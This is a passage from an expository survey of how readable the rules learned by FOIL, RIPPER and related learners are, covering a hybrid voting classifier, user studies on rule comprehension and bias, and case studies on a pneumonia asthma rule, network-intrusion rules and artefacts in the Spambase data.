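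In step 3, the partly met rule must also match almost as well as the best-matching rule for any class. With more than two classes, it can fall up to ten percentage points short. For example, if an image meets 80 per cent of the conditions of a rule for five and 75 per cent of those of a rule for six, and the network predicts six, the method returns six although the rule for five fits better.

The table gives the accuracy of the decider and of the voting method, then the share of cases with each level of justification, all as percentages.

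| Data | Decider | Voting | Rule fires | Rule partly met | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 95.4 | 94.1 | 88.4 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Heart disease | 81.3 | 77.7 | 88.5 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Diabetes | 88.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| MNIST digits | 98.95 | 97.95 | 96.4 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 84.3 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Dental bills | 89.9 | 89.7 | 77.1 | 21.9 | 1.1 |

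The method is nearly as accurate as the decider on most datasets and more accurate on the clothing images, where FOIL and RIPPER are apparently often both right when the network is wrong. On the dental bills, it is about four percentage points more accurate than RIPPER alone and gives a complete rule for 77% of the lines.

That 77 includes step 1, where the rules alone determined the class, and step 2, where XGBoost chose between them. The paper doesn't separate the two steps for the bills, but its figures for MNIST make this possible. Steps 2 and 3 classified 1,108 of the 10,000 test images, and step 3 accounts for about 346 of those. So of the 9,635 images that the table counts as having a complete rule, the network classified about 760 in step 2, and the rules alone classified about 8,870.

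When FOIL's rule for four and RIPPER's rule for nine both fire on one of those 760 images, the method shows RIPPER's rule if the network predicts nine and FOIL's rule if it predicts four. In either case, it returns the network's prediction as its answer. The image and both rules are the same in each case, so neither rule can explain why the answer is nine rather than four. The answer is nine because the network predicted nine, and nobody knows why it made that prediction.

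Still, the rule affects the decision in step 2. It was one of the two candidates before the network was used, and the network's choice of nine stood because a rule for nine had fired. In step 3, the rule matters much less, because the network chooses the class and the program then searches for a rule that fits well enough.

Nössig and colleagues compare their decider to other ways of resolving conflicts between rules, which also choose one rule over another. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a reader can recalculate a tie-break based on rule length or class frequencies, and can't recalculate a neural network's choice. But the network was far more accurate on the 1,108 MNIST images, where the voting approach was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for CN2's tie-break and 68 per cent for one based on naive Bayes.

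The rule can also justify a prediction without explaining it. If a rule for "material costs" has been right on 95 of 100 past bills, it gives a clerk a good reason to accept that classification, whatever led XGBoost to it. But the clerk should also see any rule that matched the same line and predicted another type of service, because a customer who learned of it could reasonably ask why the insurer ignored it. Nössig and colleagues suggest passing such conflicts to insurance specialists, since they may reveal inconsistencies in the training data.

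### A rule about pixels

In their earlier paper on clustering, Nössig and colleagues give this example of a rule for a handwritten zero:

```
target(V) <- black_215(V), white_325(V), white_382(V), black_386(V),
             black_443(V), white_462(V), white_466(V), white_719(V)
```

V is a 28 by 28 pixel image with its rows joined into a list of 784 pixels. Pixel 215 is therefore in row 7, column 19, counting from zero. Once the other positions are converted the same way, the rule requires three black pixels in the upper right and along the right-hand side, four white pixels near the middle, and one white pixel near the bottom.

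The syntax is as simple as the spam rule's, and anyone can check the eight pixels. But all eight lie at or to the right of the centre, so the rule tests almost nothing in the left half of the image. A closing bracket drawn in the right place would satisfy it. Like FOIL's definition of an arch, the rule contains only enough conditions to separate zeros from the other digits in the data. Moving a zero a few pixels to one side could also stop the rule from firing, although a person would see the same zero.

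A person would probably say that the figure is a zero because it is a closed loop with an empty middle, but nothing in the rule describes a loop. Michalski wanted each part of a description to be a chunk that a reader could put directly into words, and "pixel 386 is black" meets that standard only trivially. In the spam rule, by contrast, the word "remove" already means something to the reader.

Nössig and colleagues find the rules expressive, which is fair when several rules are shown together. When the rules are drawn over the images, those for narrow zeros form a tall oval with a long white centre, and those for round zeros form a wider ring. A reader can recognise this pattern even though no single rule describes it, but it shows only what FOIL learned. If the neural network settles a conflict in favour of zero, the eight pixels give some evidence that the digit is a zero, but no evidence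 of how the network recognised it.

### Rudin's objection and the reply

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Her argument that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere applies to the ones above. Sushil and colleagues' rules miss about three in ten of the network's decisions, and SHAP-FOIL's heart disease rules must sometimes disagree with the model they are meant to explain.

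Nössig and colleagues take a position on Rudin's argument without answering it directly. They cite a 2019 article by Rudin and Joanna Radin and accept that interpretable models sometimes match black boxes, but say that black boxes are generally still more accurate. They also distinguish their voting approach from LIME and SHAP, which examine a model's prediction after it is made. In the voting approach, the rules come from the data and take part in the decision. They add that their partner Allianz cared more about making a classification easy to understand than about making the whole procedure transparent.

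The reply works for step 1, where the rules determine the decision and the explanation is faithful. It works only partly for step 2, because the rules supply the candidates and the black box picks one. It fails for step 3, where the program looks for a supporting rule after the black box has chosen, much as a post-hoc explanation would. Allianz's preference may be sensible for dental bills, where a wrong classification costs some money and a clerk can correct it. It would be harder to defend for a prison sentence, the kind of decision Rudin had in mind.

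Another option is to stop after step 1 and send the remaining cases to a person, which would satisfy Rudin and keep much of the accuracy. On MNIST, the published figures imply that FOIL and RIPPER agreed on about 89 per cent of the images and were right on about 98.5 per cent of those. A person would have to look at the other 11 per cent. That would cost too much for reading digits, but an insurer that already employs clerks might accept it.

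Agreement between the rule learners doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Nössig and colleagues used the true labels as a perfect decider, accuracy on MNIST rose only to 98.5 per cent. On roughly 130 images, FOIL and RIPPER had agreed on the wrong digit in step 1, each with a complete rule to support it, so the method never consulted the decider.

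## Experiments on how people read rules

In the introduction to the RIPPER paper, Cohen called rule sets "relatively easy for people to understand", citing a 1991 work by Catlett. He did not test this claim, since his experiments measured only error rates and running times. Other researchers have since shown rules to students, doctors, finance workers and paid online volunteers, but only a few used rules from FOIL, RIPPER or a close relative.

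These experiments measure several different things, often all called interpretability. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Many researchers also record how long people take and how much they trust the model. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 people predicted the moves of a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded their accuracy and response times, and after four trials asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

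Readers' accuracy is the most important measure of whether a rule explains a classifier's output. If someone reads a rule and still can't predict what the classifier will do, or what it would do if the case were slightly different, the rule hasn't explained much to them. Response time measures how much effort the explanation takes. Ratings of trust and plausibility measure only whether people accept a rule, and people can accept a rule they have misread.

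### RIPPER's rules for sorting e-mail

The most direct test of RIPPER's rules on human readers is in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007). The test used 122 emails that an employee of Enron, an American energy company, had filed under "Personal", "Resume", "Bankrupt" and "Enron News". RIPPER learned to sort them with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for Naive Bayes, which adds up a weight for each word.

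Thirteen students with no background in computer science checked the programs' choices. Each student spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation:

- **Rules:** the RIPPER rule that had fired, followed by all the other rules.
- **Keywords:** up to five words in the message that had counted most towards the folder naive Bayes chose, and up to five that had counted most against it.
- **Similar message:** an e-mail from the training data that had strongly influenced naive Bayes, with the most important shared words highlighted.

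In a short test after each block, the students first predicted where the program would file a new message. Nearly all got this right after seeing rules or keywords, but only 4 of the 13 did after seeing similar messages. They then explained why the program had filed another message as it did. After seeing RIPPER's rules, most answered with a rule, and some came close to the actual one. After seeing keywords, nearly all answered with keywords, and some of these were correct.

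At the end, the students ranked the three kinds of explanation. The table shows how many put each one first.

| Explanation | Understood best | Liked best |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 9 | 7 |
| Keywords | 3 | 3 |
| Similar message | 1 | 3 |

Rules beat keywords much more clearly in the rankings than in the test. Still, the test supports Cohen's remark for a small rule set, because untrained people could use the rules to predict what RIPPER would do.

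It is less clear what the students learned from the rules. One rule put a message in "Resume" if it came from Toni Graham, and a student called this "a really good filter". Another put a message in "Personal" if it did not contain "Enron", "process", "term" or "link". Anyone can apply that rule, but none of its conditions describe what makes a message personal.

RIPPER learns no rules for the most common class, which in this experiment was "Enron News". But "Personal" had just as many messages, 36, according to a longer account of the experiment, *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009). If the tie had gone the other way, the students would have read rules for "Enron News", and any message that matched none of them would have been classified as "Personal".

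Some students also wanted more than a rule they could apply. One preferred seeing similar messages to seeing rules because the program seemed to be "just spitting a bunch of rules with no reason behind it". Another correctly explained why a message had gone to "Enron News" by default, but the suggested improvements to RIPPER included removing the default rule.

Understanding the rules did not clearly help the students catch mistakes. They could overrule the program, and after their corrections accuracy was 71 to 72 per cent with all three kinds of explanation. With the rules, some students got through fewer messages when the predictions were more accurate. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that errors may be harder to spot when they are rare, but thirteen students are too few to settle this.

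### Rules against weights

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared small decision trees with tables of weights in a much larger experiment. A neural network had learned to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous and wines as high or low quality, using six attributes for each. The 340 participants predicted the network's answers. Some saw a decision tree that imitated the network, some saw a weight for each attribute, and some saw one or the other at random. The trees and weights matched the network on 90 per cent of the cases shown, so a person who applied either one perfectly would score about 90 per cent.

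In some trials the researchers hid the explanation, so people had to rely on memory. People who had learned from trees scored 78.7 per cent on mushrooms with the tree in view and 63.9 per cent without it, and on wine they scored 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. People who had learned from weights did about as well with the table hidden as with it in view.

Neither trees nor weights were the better explanation on both subjects. When people could see the explanation, those using weights scored 65.6 per cent on mushrooms, 13 points below those using trees. When it was hidden, the weights group scored 72.3 per cent on wine, 8 points above the tree group. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because wine quality rises or falls more steadily with each attribute, which a weight captures well, while the mushroom data are less regular and suit a tree's branches.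 They also note that earlier comparisons of rules and weights gave conflicting results.

In the second half of the experiment, people had to change one attribute so that the network would change its answer. This is close to what a refused applicant wants to know. On the wine data, people succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with trees. There was no significant difference on the mushroom data.

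How people read trees probably does not fully explain the trees' poor result on wine. A tree that imitates a network can put a threshold in a slightly different place, so a change that crosses the tree's threshold may not change the network's prediction. People who had seen trees also made smaller changes, perhaps because they remembered the thresholds and moved values just past them. This mismatch would not arise if the tree were itself the classifier. Readers of RIPPER's rules would face a different problem, because making one rule fail does not change the prediction if another rule for the same class still fires.

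Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, nearly half of everyone they recruited, for failing a simple comprehension check. The scores therefore describe people who had already understood the format and leave out many who might have found rules hard.

In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read four versions of a model for loan decisions and a model for detecting fraud. One version was an equation that multiplies features together, and the others were simplified rules. Two of these rules gave points for features, and the third, a "directional" rule, presumably stated whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction. Participants said how a given condition would affect the prediction, and 92 to 100 per cent of their answers were correct for every version.

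Even so, people rated all three simplified rules as easier to understand than the equation. Preferences also varied by job. People in finance and risk chose the directional rule in 57 per cent of cases and a points-based one in 29 per cent, while AI researchers chose a points-based rule in 72 per cent of cases and the directional one in 18 per cent. Nearly everyone had understood every version, so these preferences are weak evidence of which one explains the model best, but they can help a bank choose a format its staff will use.

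### Length and structure

RIPPER's designers and users usually assume that short rule sets are easy to read. The best support for this comes from tests in which people apply a model. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Huysmans and co-workers (2011) in which people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence as models grew, though the effect was weaker in parts of the experiment. Huysmans and co-workers concluded that a model may stop being useful in practice above a certain size. Piltaver and co-workers (2016) found a clear link between the size of a decision tree and how hard it was to use.

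Small differences in size may not matter. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave some people trees two levels deep and others trees three levels deep, and found no significant effect on the scores. A tree with two levels has at most four paths and one with three has at most eight, far fewer than the 175 rules RIPPER can learn from a large dataset.

Results differ when researchers ask people which model seems easier to understand. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed 100 students pairs of models learned from the same data by several programs, including RIPPER. The students judged the larger models more comprehensible for a dataset on labour negotiations, which they were expected to know something about, but the smaller models more comprehensible for the other dataset, on fitting contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help people who know the subject and burden people who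 don't. This explanation is reasonable, but the students gave opinions and did not have to use the models, so the larger models may only have seemed easier to understand.

Medical experts in an earlier study by Kononenko (1993) also rejected the rules from a decision-tree learner as too short. They preferred naive Bayes, which showed evidence for and against a diagnosis from every attribute. A doctor who expects a diagnosis to take account of ten findings may find a rule with two conditions hard to accept, even if it is right just as often.

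The way rules build on one another may matter as much as their number. A classifier that checks whether an even or odd number of five attributes are true needs 16 rules with five conditions each if it uses a flat list of the kind RIPPER learns. It needs only eight rules with two conditions each if the rules can define intermediate concepts, such as whether an odd number of the last two attributes are true. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that the shorter version is much easier to understand, but they know of no psychological research that proves it.

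Intermediate concepts make an explanation more compact, but they also give the reader another idea to process. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes this trade-off. An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), gives an example about an alien's behaviour. The explanation first defines "windy" to mean that the alien is checking the news or coughing, and then uses "windy" in later rules. This shortens each of those rules, but the reader has to remember what "windy" stands for.

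Schmid and co-workers (2017) tested whether logic programs are easier to understand when their intermediate concepts have meaningful names. They showed people programs defining family relations, such as grandfather and ancestor, and timed their answers to questions about a family tree. The results partly confirmed that programs are easier to understand when their structure makes them shorter. But people were not consistently faster with meaningful names than with meaningless ones, and asking them to think of good names themselves did not help either. The findings about names may not hold for larger programs, where a reader has more to remember.

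### Learning a task from rules

People can read a rule to learn about the subject itself, as a chess beginner might read FOIL's rules for illegal positions. To test whether this works, researchers need to measure whether reading the rules makes people better at the task. Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and their colleagues have done this with first-order rules learned by inductive logic programming, the field FOIL belongs to. In their first study, as Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it, people applied what they had learned to new problems. The researchers also recorded how long people studied a rule and whether they could give it a suitable name.

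*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) turns this into a formula:

```
explanatory effect  =  people's performance with the learned rules
                       -  people's performance without them
```

A set of rules is beneficial if its effect on people's accuracy is positive and harmful if the effect is negative. If people classify 70 per cent of new cases correctly after studying examples alone and 80 per cent after seeing rules learned from the same examples, the effect is 10 percentage points. If the rules lower their score to 60 per cent, the effect is minus 10 points, even if the rules look clear.

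Muggleton and Schmid (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, report that their first study gave the first evidence that machine-learned rules can measurably improve people's understanding of simple classification tasks. A later study, in which people learned a game, found both beneficial and harmful effects. A wrong rule could clearly do harm, but a correct one might too if it takes so many steps that people lose their place and do worse than they would have with their own rough method.

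The 2022 study examined how the order of teaching affects understanding. People understood some pairs of tasks better when they learned them in a particular order, and for some pairs, seeing learned rules for the first task helped them with the second. When the tasks grew gradually more complex, people rediscovered divide-and-conquer strategies, which solve a problem by splitting it into smaller ones.

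These experiments are better evidence of a rule's value as an explanation than any rating, because people who do better on new cases have learned something true about the task. But most of the experiments used tasks with exact rules. Doctors who memorised the diabetes rule might match the classifier's predictions very well without getting any better at recognising diabetes.

### Rules that contradict medical knowledge

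A rule can be easy to apply even though no expert would use it. *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) describes this problem with FOCL, a descendant of FOIL, in detecting early dementia. The data came from two standard tests in which patients answer questions about the date and place, repeat and later recall an address, and do similar tasks. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold, but FOCL learned rules that used individual questions along with the patient's age, sex and education.

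One of its rule lists read, slightly simplified:

```
if education > 5 years
   and does not know the date
   and does not know the name of a nearby street       then normal
else if needed > 2 repetitions to recite the address
   and age > 86                                        then normal
else if education > 9 years
   and < 2 mistakes recalling the address              then normal
else                                                        impaired
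```

In the first rule, not knowing the date is a sign of health. In the second, needing several attempts to repeat an address is a sign of health. A doctor could easily understand both rules but would have no reason to believe them.

Pazzani and colleagues give two causes, both of which apply to any learner that adds one condition at a time. First, useless conditions can look good by chance once few examples remain, which is the problem that led Shakerin and Gupta to bring in a black box. Second, several conditions often score about equally well, so the learner may pick one that makes no sense over a sensible one.

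The researchers told FOCL which direction made sense for each attribute. For example, more errors could count only towards impairment, and more education only towards normality. FOCL then ignored every condition that broke these constraints. Over 50 random splits of the data, it was 90.7 per cent accurate with the constraints and 90.6 per cent without them. The unconstrained lists averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 went in the wrong direction. The constrained lists averaged 4.30 conditions, all in the right direction.

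Pazzani and colleagues also reversed all the constraints, so that more errors could count only as a sign of health. Accuracy fell only to 88.1 per cent, still well above the 82.6 per cent that C4.5rules achieved on the same data without constraints. A list of rules that contradicts medical knowledge throughout can therefore be nearly as accurate as a sensible one.

*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018) compares rules learned with and without such constraints for two problems, screening for dementia and assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Experts said how willing they would be to use each rule in practice. On average, they were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

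This measures acceptance, but it is more informative than most ratings because the experts knew the subject and had a good reason for their preference. The constraints also check each condition against what an expert would expect, which the covering loop does not do. They can still allow a bad rule. One constrained list classified every patient with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever their answers, and many neurologists would surely object to that. Constraints can also hide a discovery, since a surprising condition is sometimes true, and Pazzani and colleagues accept that such conditions might lead to new research.

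### Long rules can be more believable

To test plausibility by itself, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules that made the same prediction and were about equally accurate, and asked which seemed more plausible. One rule was usually longer than the other. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of aniseed, and the long one if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

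Over five experiments, 390 paid volunteers in the United States, Britain and Canada gave nearly 3,000 judgments. The researchers chose topics that people could follow but could not judge reliably. They also told participants that they did not need to check whether the rules were correct, so the answers show first impressions.

The table gives the results of the first experiment. The correlation runs from -1 to 1, and a positive number means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

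| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | -0.01 |

People preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and had no clear preference on the other two topics. They did not favour short rules on any of the four, even though RIPPER's pruning and description-length test both push towards them. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules, so something particular to those rules could have produced it.

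In the second experiment, the researchers checked whether people understood "and". In a rule, "and" means that both conditions must hold, but in everyday English "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other. New participants first had to answer questions that required the logical meaning. For example, one rule in a pair might contain two conditions that can never both be true, and the participant had to prefer the other rule. The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms.

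Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities, where the correlation fell from 0.20 to -0.03. For mushrooms it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. So at least for cities, people probably found longer rules more plausible partly because they thought each extra condition made a rule cover more cases, when it actually makes the rule cover fewer.

Other experiments in the series looked at what else makes a rule believable. People rated separately how relevant each condition seemed to the prediction. For cities, a rule's plausibility correlated slightly more with the relevance of its most relevant condition (0.31) than with the average relevance of all its conditions (0.29). For mushrooms, the first correlation was 0.27 and the second was slightly negative. A single convincing condition may therefore be enough to make people accept a rule. In the spam rule, the word "remove"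 could lead a reader to accept the odd limit on "hp" without questioning it.

Earlier work by the same researchers suggests that people also trust rules whose conditions seem to belong together. People were more likely to accept a rule that predicts a high quality of life for European capitals of culture with many book publishers than one that predicts it for capitals of culture where people founded many airlines. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that a rule learner can favour related conditions without losing much accuracy. In French unemployment data, for example, latitude, longitude, population and area can all separate mainland France from its overseas departments, so the learner can choose two that are related.

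This makes rules more pleasant to read, but it doesn't make them better explanations of unemployment. Latitude and longitude sound better together than latitude and population, but both pairs make the same split, and neither shows what about the overseas departments matters.

### Biases in reading a single rule

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, review twenty biases that could affect how people read learned rules. They ran no experiments of their own, and most of the evidence comes from studies unrelated to machine learning. They also warn that people who find a rule plausible do not necessarily understand it, and that in many cases the opposite is true.

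There is direct evidence that people reading rules are insensitive to sample size. They tend to give too much weight to how often a rule is right and too little to how many cases that figure is based on. Suppose one rule for predicting good films is right for 80 of the 100 films it covers, while another, about a particular director, is right for 9 of 10. The second has a higher observed accuracy, but the evidence doesn't show which rule is more reliable, because a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for true accuracy runs from about 60 to 98 per cent for the second rule and from 71 to 87 per cent for the first.

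Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with the film rules. When people saw only the rules, neither accuracy nor the number of films covered affected which one they preferred. When people also saw both figures, they tended to choose the more accurate rule (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films covered still had no clear effect. In one pair, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 per cent) and the other for 29 of 55 (53 per cent), a difference far too small to mean anything with only 55 films.

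RIPPER's pruning score also ignores how many cases a rule covers. If it overrates a rule that covers only a few, a reader who ignores coverage too is unlikely to notice. Longer rules are particularly prone to being overrated, because each added condition can raise accuracy on the training data while reducing the number of cases the rule covers.

Several other biases in the review matter for the kinds of rules that FOIL and RIPPER produce:

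- **Confusing a rule with its reverse.** People may read a discriminative rule as if it were a characteristic one.
- **Treating all conditions as equally important.** One condition in a RIPPER rule may do nearly all the work, but the printed rule gives no sign of this.
- **Giving more weight to what comes first.** The first condition in a RIPPER rule is often the most useful, but the first rules in a RIPPER list are about the rarest class, which may matter least to the reader.
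- **Believing what one has read several times.** When the wittgenstein package turns one threshold on proline into four rules about separate ranges, the repetition may make proline seem better supported than a single rule would.

Kliegr and colleagues suggest a remedy for each bias, and most of the remedies change only how a program displays a rule. The program could print "80 of the 100 films that matched this rule had good ratings" instead of "confidence 80 per cent, support 10 per cent", because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages. It could also repeat the subject in each condition, as in "the film came out in 2006 and the film is in English", to make clear that both must hold. Drawing the conditions as a path through a tree might also help. The researchers say that such remedies need more testing, and the evidence for some of them is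 mixed. For example, training in logic made people less likely to judge that two things together are more probable than one of them alone, but many still made this error.

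## Reports from medicine, network security and e-mail

Only a few published cases describe people who came across learned rules in their own work and had to decide what to do about them, unlike the doctors in the experiments above, who judged rules that researchers gave them. People are more likely to write up a case when the rules turned out to be useful, and the cases lack a comparison group that did the same work without rules. They can show that a readable rule made a difference once, but not how often this happens.

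### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a University of Pittsburgh project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They trained several kinds of model on these records to predict which patients would die.

One of these models, a rule learner, produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Rich Caruana, who had trained the project's neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications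 Such As Health Care* (2017) that he asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. They added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

The rule matched the data, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide which patients to send home. Suppose 6 per cent of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, compared with 11 per cent of all patients, but 20 per cent of asthma patients would die if treated at home. Only the first two figures would be in the data, and the project needed the third. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, state that they had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this by assigning patients to home or hospital at random, because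 some severely ill people would have been sent home.

Caruana points out that the same pattern would be useful to an insurer deciding how much money to set aside for patients who survive, because asthma patients are more likely to survive under the usual treatment. The rule would explain the model's prediction equally well in both cases, but it is a good reason only for the insurer's decision.

### Which rule learner it was

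The only rule learner in the project's published comparison is RL (Rule Learner), not FOIL or RIPPER. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes it. Like FOIL and RIPPER, RL starts with general rules and makes them more specific. It keeps every rule that is reliable enough and covers at least one new case. Four runs with different reliability thresholds produced 738 rules, and a second program, OP, selected between 90 and 427 of them for each model. When the selected rules disagreed about a patient, the model chose the prediction whose rules had the greater total strength. It classified patients whom no rule covered as high risk.

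OP could treat one kind of mistake as worse than the other. The doctors wanted a death rate of at most about 1 per cent among patients classified as low risk. When OP penalized both mistakes equally, the rules classified about 90 per cent of the test patients correctly, but 422 of the 4,305 they classified as low risk died. When it penalized wrongly predicting "low risk" 30 times as heavily as wrongly predicting "high risk", only 15 of 1,521 died, which met the doctors' goal. These rules classified only about 45 per cent of patients correctly, because they classified most survivors as high risk.

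Neither paper from the 1990s mentions the asthma rule. The account comes from a member of the project, who reported it about twenty years later. There is little reason to doubt it, because Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a modern model on data from the same patients.

### What the project did about it

The neural network was the project's most accurate model. The researchers assumed that it had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct that. But they couldn't inspect the network for similar mistakes, such as treating pregnant women as low risk because hospitals look after them closely, so they decided against using it on patients. They chose logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each attribute. The regression model had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see that the weight had the wrong sign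 and change it.

They lost little accuracy by doing this. Cooper and colleagues compared eight models by the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and all eight rates were within one percentage point of each other. The case supports Rudin's view that readable models can compete with black boxes on data like these. It is weaker evidence for accepting a large loss of accuracy, since the doctors never had to make that choice.

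Caruana and colleagues say that removing a dangerous rule from a rule set is easy but may not be enough. One of RL's other rules predicts low risk for patients under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. A 20-year-old with asthma could match this rule and still be classified as low risk. To protect such patients, someone would have to add an asthma rule strong enough to outvote the others. In a simple weighted sum, asthma has one weight, so changing it affects every patient with asthma.

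The rules also missed some similar patterns. The curves of the modern model, a close relative of the explainable boosting machine, showed a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana also lists heart disease. The likely reason is again that these patients get more care and get it sooner, though nobody has confirmed this. RL had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody asked the doctors about them in the 1990s. Someone who reads every rule in a rule set can still miss a pattern in the data, because the learner may not have turned it into a rule.

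### Why a covering learner cannot find causes

The asthma rule is a mistake only if someone takes it to mean that asthma protects people. Nössig and colleagues invite this kind of reading by calling rules like the diabetes rule "causal". They use the diabetes rule to argue that doctors and patients will trust a prediction more if they can understand the rule behind it. The rule is only an illustration, and they do not say which program or data produced it, so its numbers may not come from a learner. But a covering learner could produce a similar rule, and calling that rule causal would still be wrong.

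FOIL gain depends only on how many positive and negative examples a condition covers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, including 160 of the 200 whose insulin is between 140 and 170. The insulin condition then has a gain of 226 bits. High insulin might contribute to the disease. The disease might also raise insulin, since people whose bodies respond poorly to insulin tend to produce more of it. Or someone might have filled in missing readings in a way that depended on the diagnosis. The learner returns the same rule in all three cases, so a doctor can't determine from the rule alone whether lowering insulin would help.

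Removing covered examples causes a further problem. Here is an invented group of 400 patients:

| Patients | Number | With diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Older and heavier | 100 | 90 |
| Older and lighter | 100 | 40 |
| Younger and heavier | 100 | 20 |
| Younger and lighter | 100 | 10 |

Diabetes is more common among heavier patients in both age groups. RIPPER would first learn that older, heavier patients have diabetes, then remove all 100 of them. Among the remaining patients, 20 per cent of the heavier ones and 25 per cent of the lighter ones have diabetes, because all the remaining older patients are lighter. Being lighter now has a small positive gain as a sign of diabetes. RIPPER would choose "older" next in this example, since its gain is larger. But if the data did not include age directly, and the first rule had used something that only partly reflects it, a later rule could easily require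 a patient to be lighter.

A person needs an experiment or outside knowledge to decide whether a rule describes a cause. The Pittsburgh doctors had outside knowledge. Cooper and colleagues also suggested an ethical experiment in which researchers would give a prediction tool to some doctors, chosen at random, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. This would show whether the tool helps, but not whether any particular rule is causal.

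### Rules for network attacks

In the late 1990s, Wenke Lee and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University used RIPPER to learn rules for detecting attacks on computer networks. They trained it on records of connections labelled as normal or as a particular kind of attack. One of the rules labels a connection a "smurf" attack if it carries ping messages, which check whether a machine is responding, and at least five connections in the previous two seconds went to the same machine using the same service.

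In a smurf attack, the attacker pings many computers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the replies flood the victim. A network administrator would recognise the rule as a partial description of this. Because the flood is the attack itself, the rule comes much closer to explaining why a connection is harmful than "remove" does to explaining why an e-mail is spam.

RIPPER could learn such a rule only because the data included counts over the previous two seconds, which the raw records did not contain. Lee and Stolfo obtained attributes like these by comparing patterns common in attacks with patterns in normal traffic. Much of what makes the rule a good explanation therefore comes from work done before RIPPER ran.

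The learned rules detected kinds of attack that were in the training data much better than some new kinds, particularly new ways of overloading a machine or breaking in from outside. This is to be expected, because the rules contain only enough conditions to separate the attacks in the data from normal traffic. An administrator could use the smurf rule to explain an alarm, but could not assume that the network was safe when there was no alarm.

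### Whose mail "hp" comes from

The spam rule requires "hp" to make up at most 0.5 per cent of an e-mail's words. The documentation for the data, *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999), shows why. The data's creators worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Palo Alto, California. They collected spam from the company's postmaster and from people who had saved it, and legitimate messages from filed work and personal e-mail. In the data, "hp" makes up about 0.9 per cent of the words in legitimate messages and about 0.02 per cent of the words in spam.

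So the condition on "hp" mostly checks that a message is not ordinary company mail. The documentation warns about two similar signs of legitimate mail, the name "george" and the telephone area code 650, because one of the four creators was George Forman and 650 was the laboratory's area code. Hopkins and colleagues say such words are useful in a personal spam filter, but anyone building a general one should hide them or collect legitimate mail from many more people.

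If a hospital used the spam rule, the "hp" condition would protect almost none of its legitimate mail, because almost none of that mail would mention "hp". A colleague's message that used "remove" and "business" often enough would count as spam. A 200-word advertisement for printer ink that mentioned "hp" twice would escape the rule, because the word would make up 1 per cent of the text.

A person reading the rule can see that "hp" is a strange thing to test for and look for the reason, which would be much harder with a neural network. But the rule doesn't give the reason, and finding it requires the documentation, just as understanding the asthma rule required a meeting with doctors.

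### Filing e-mail

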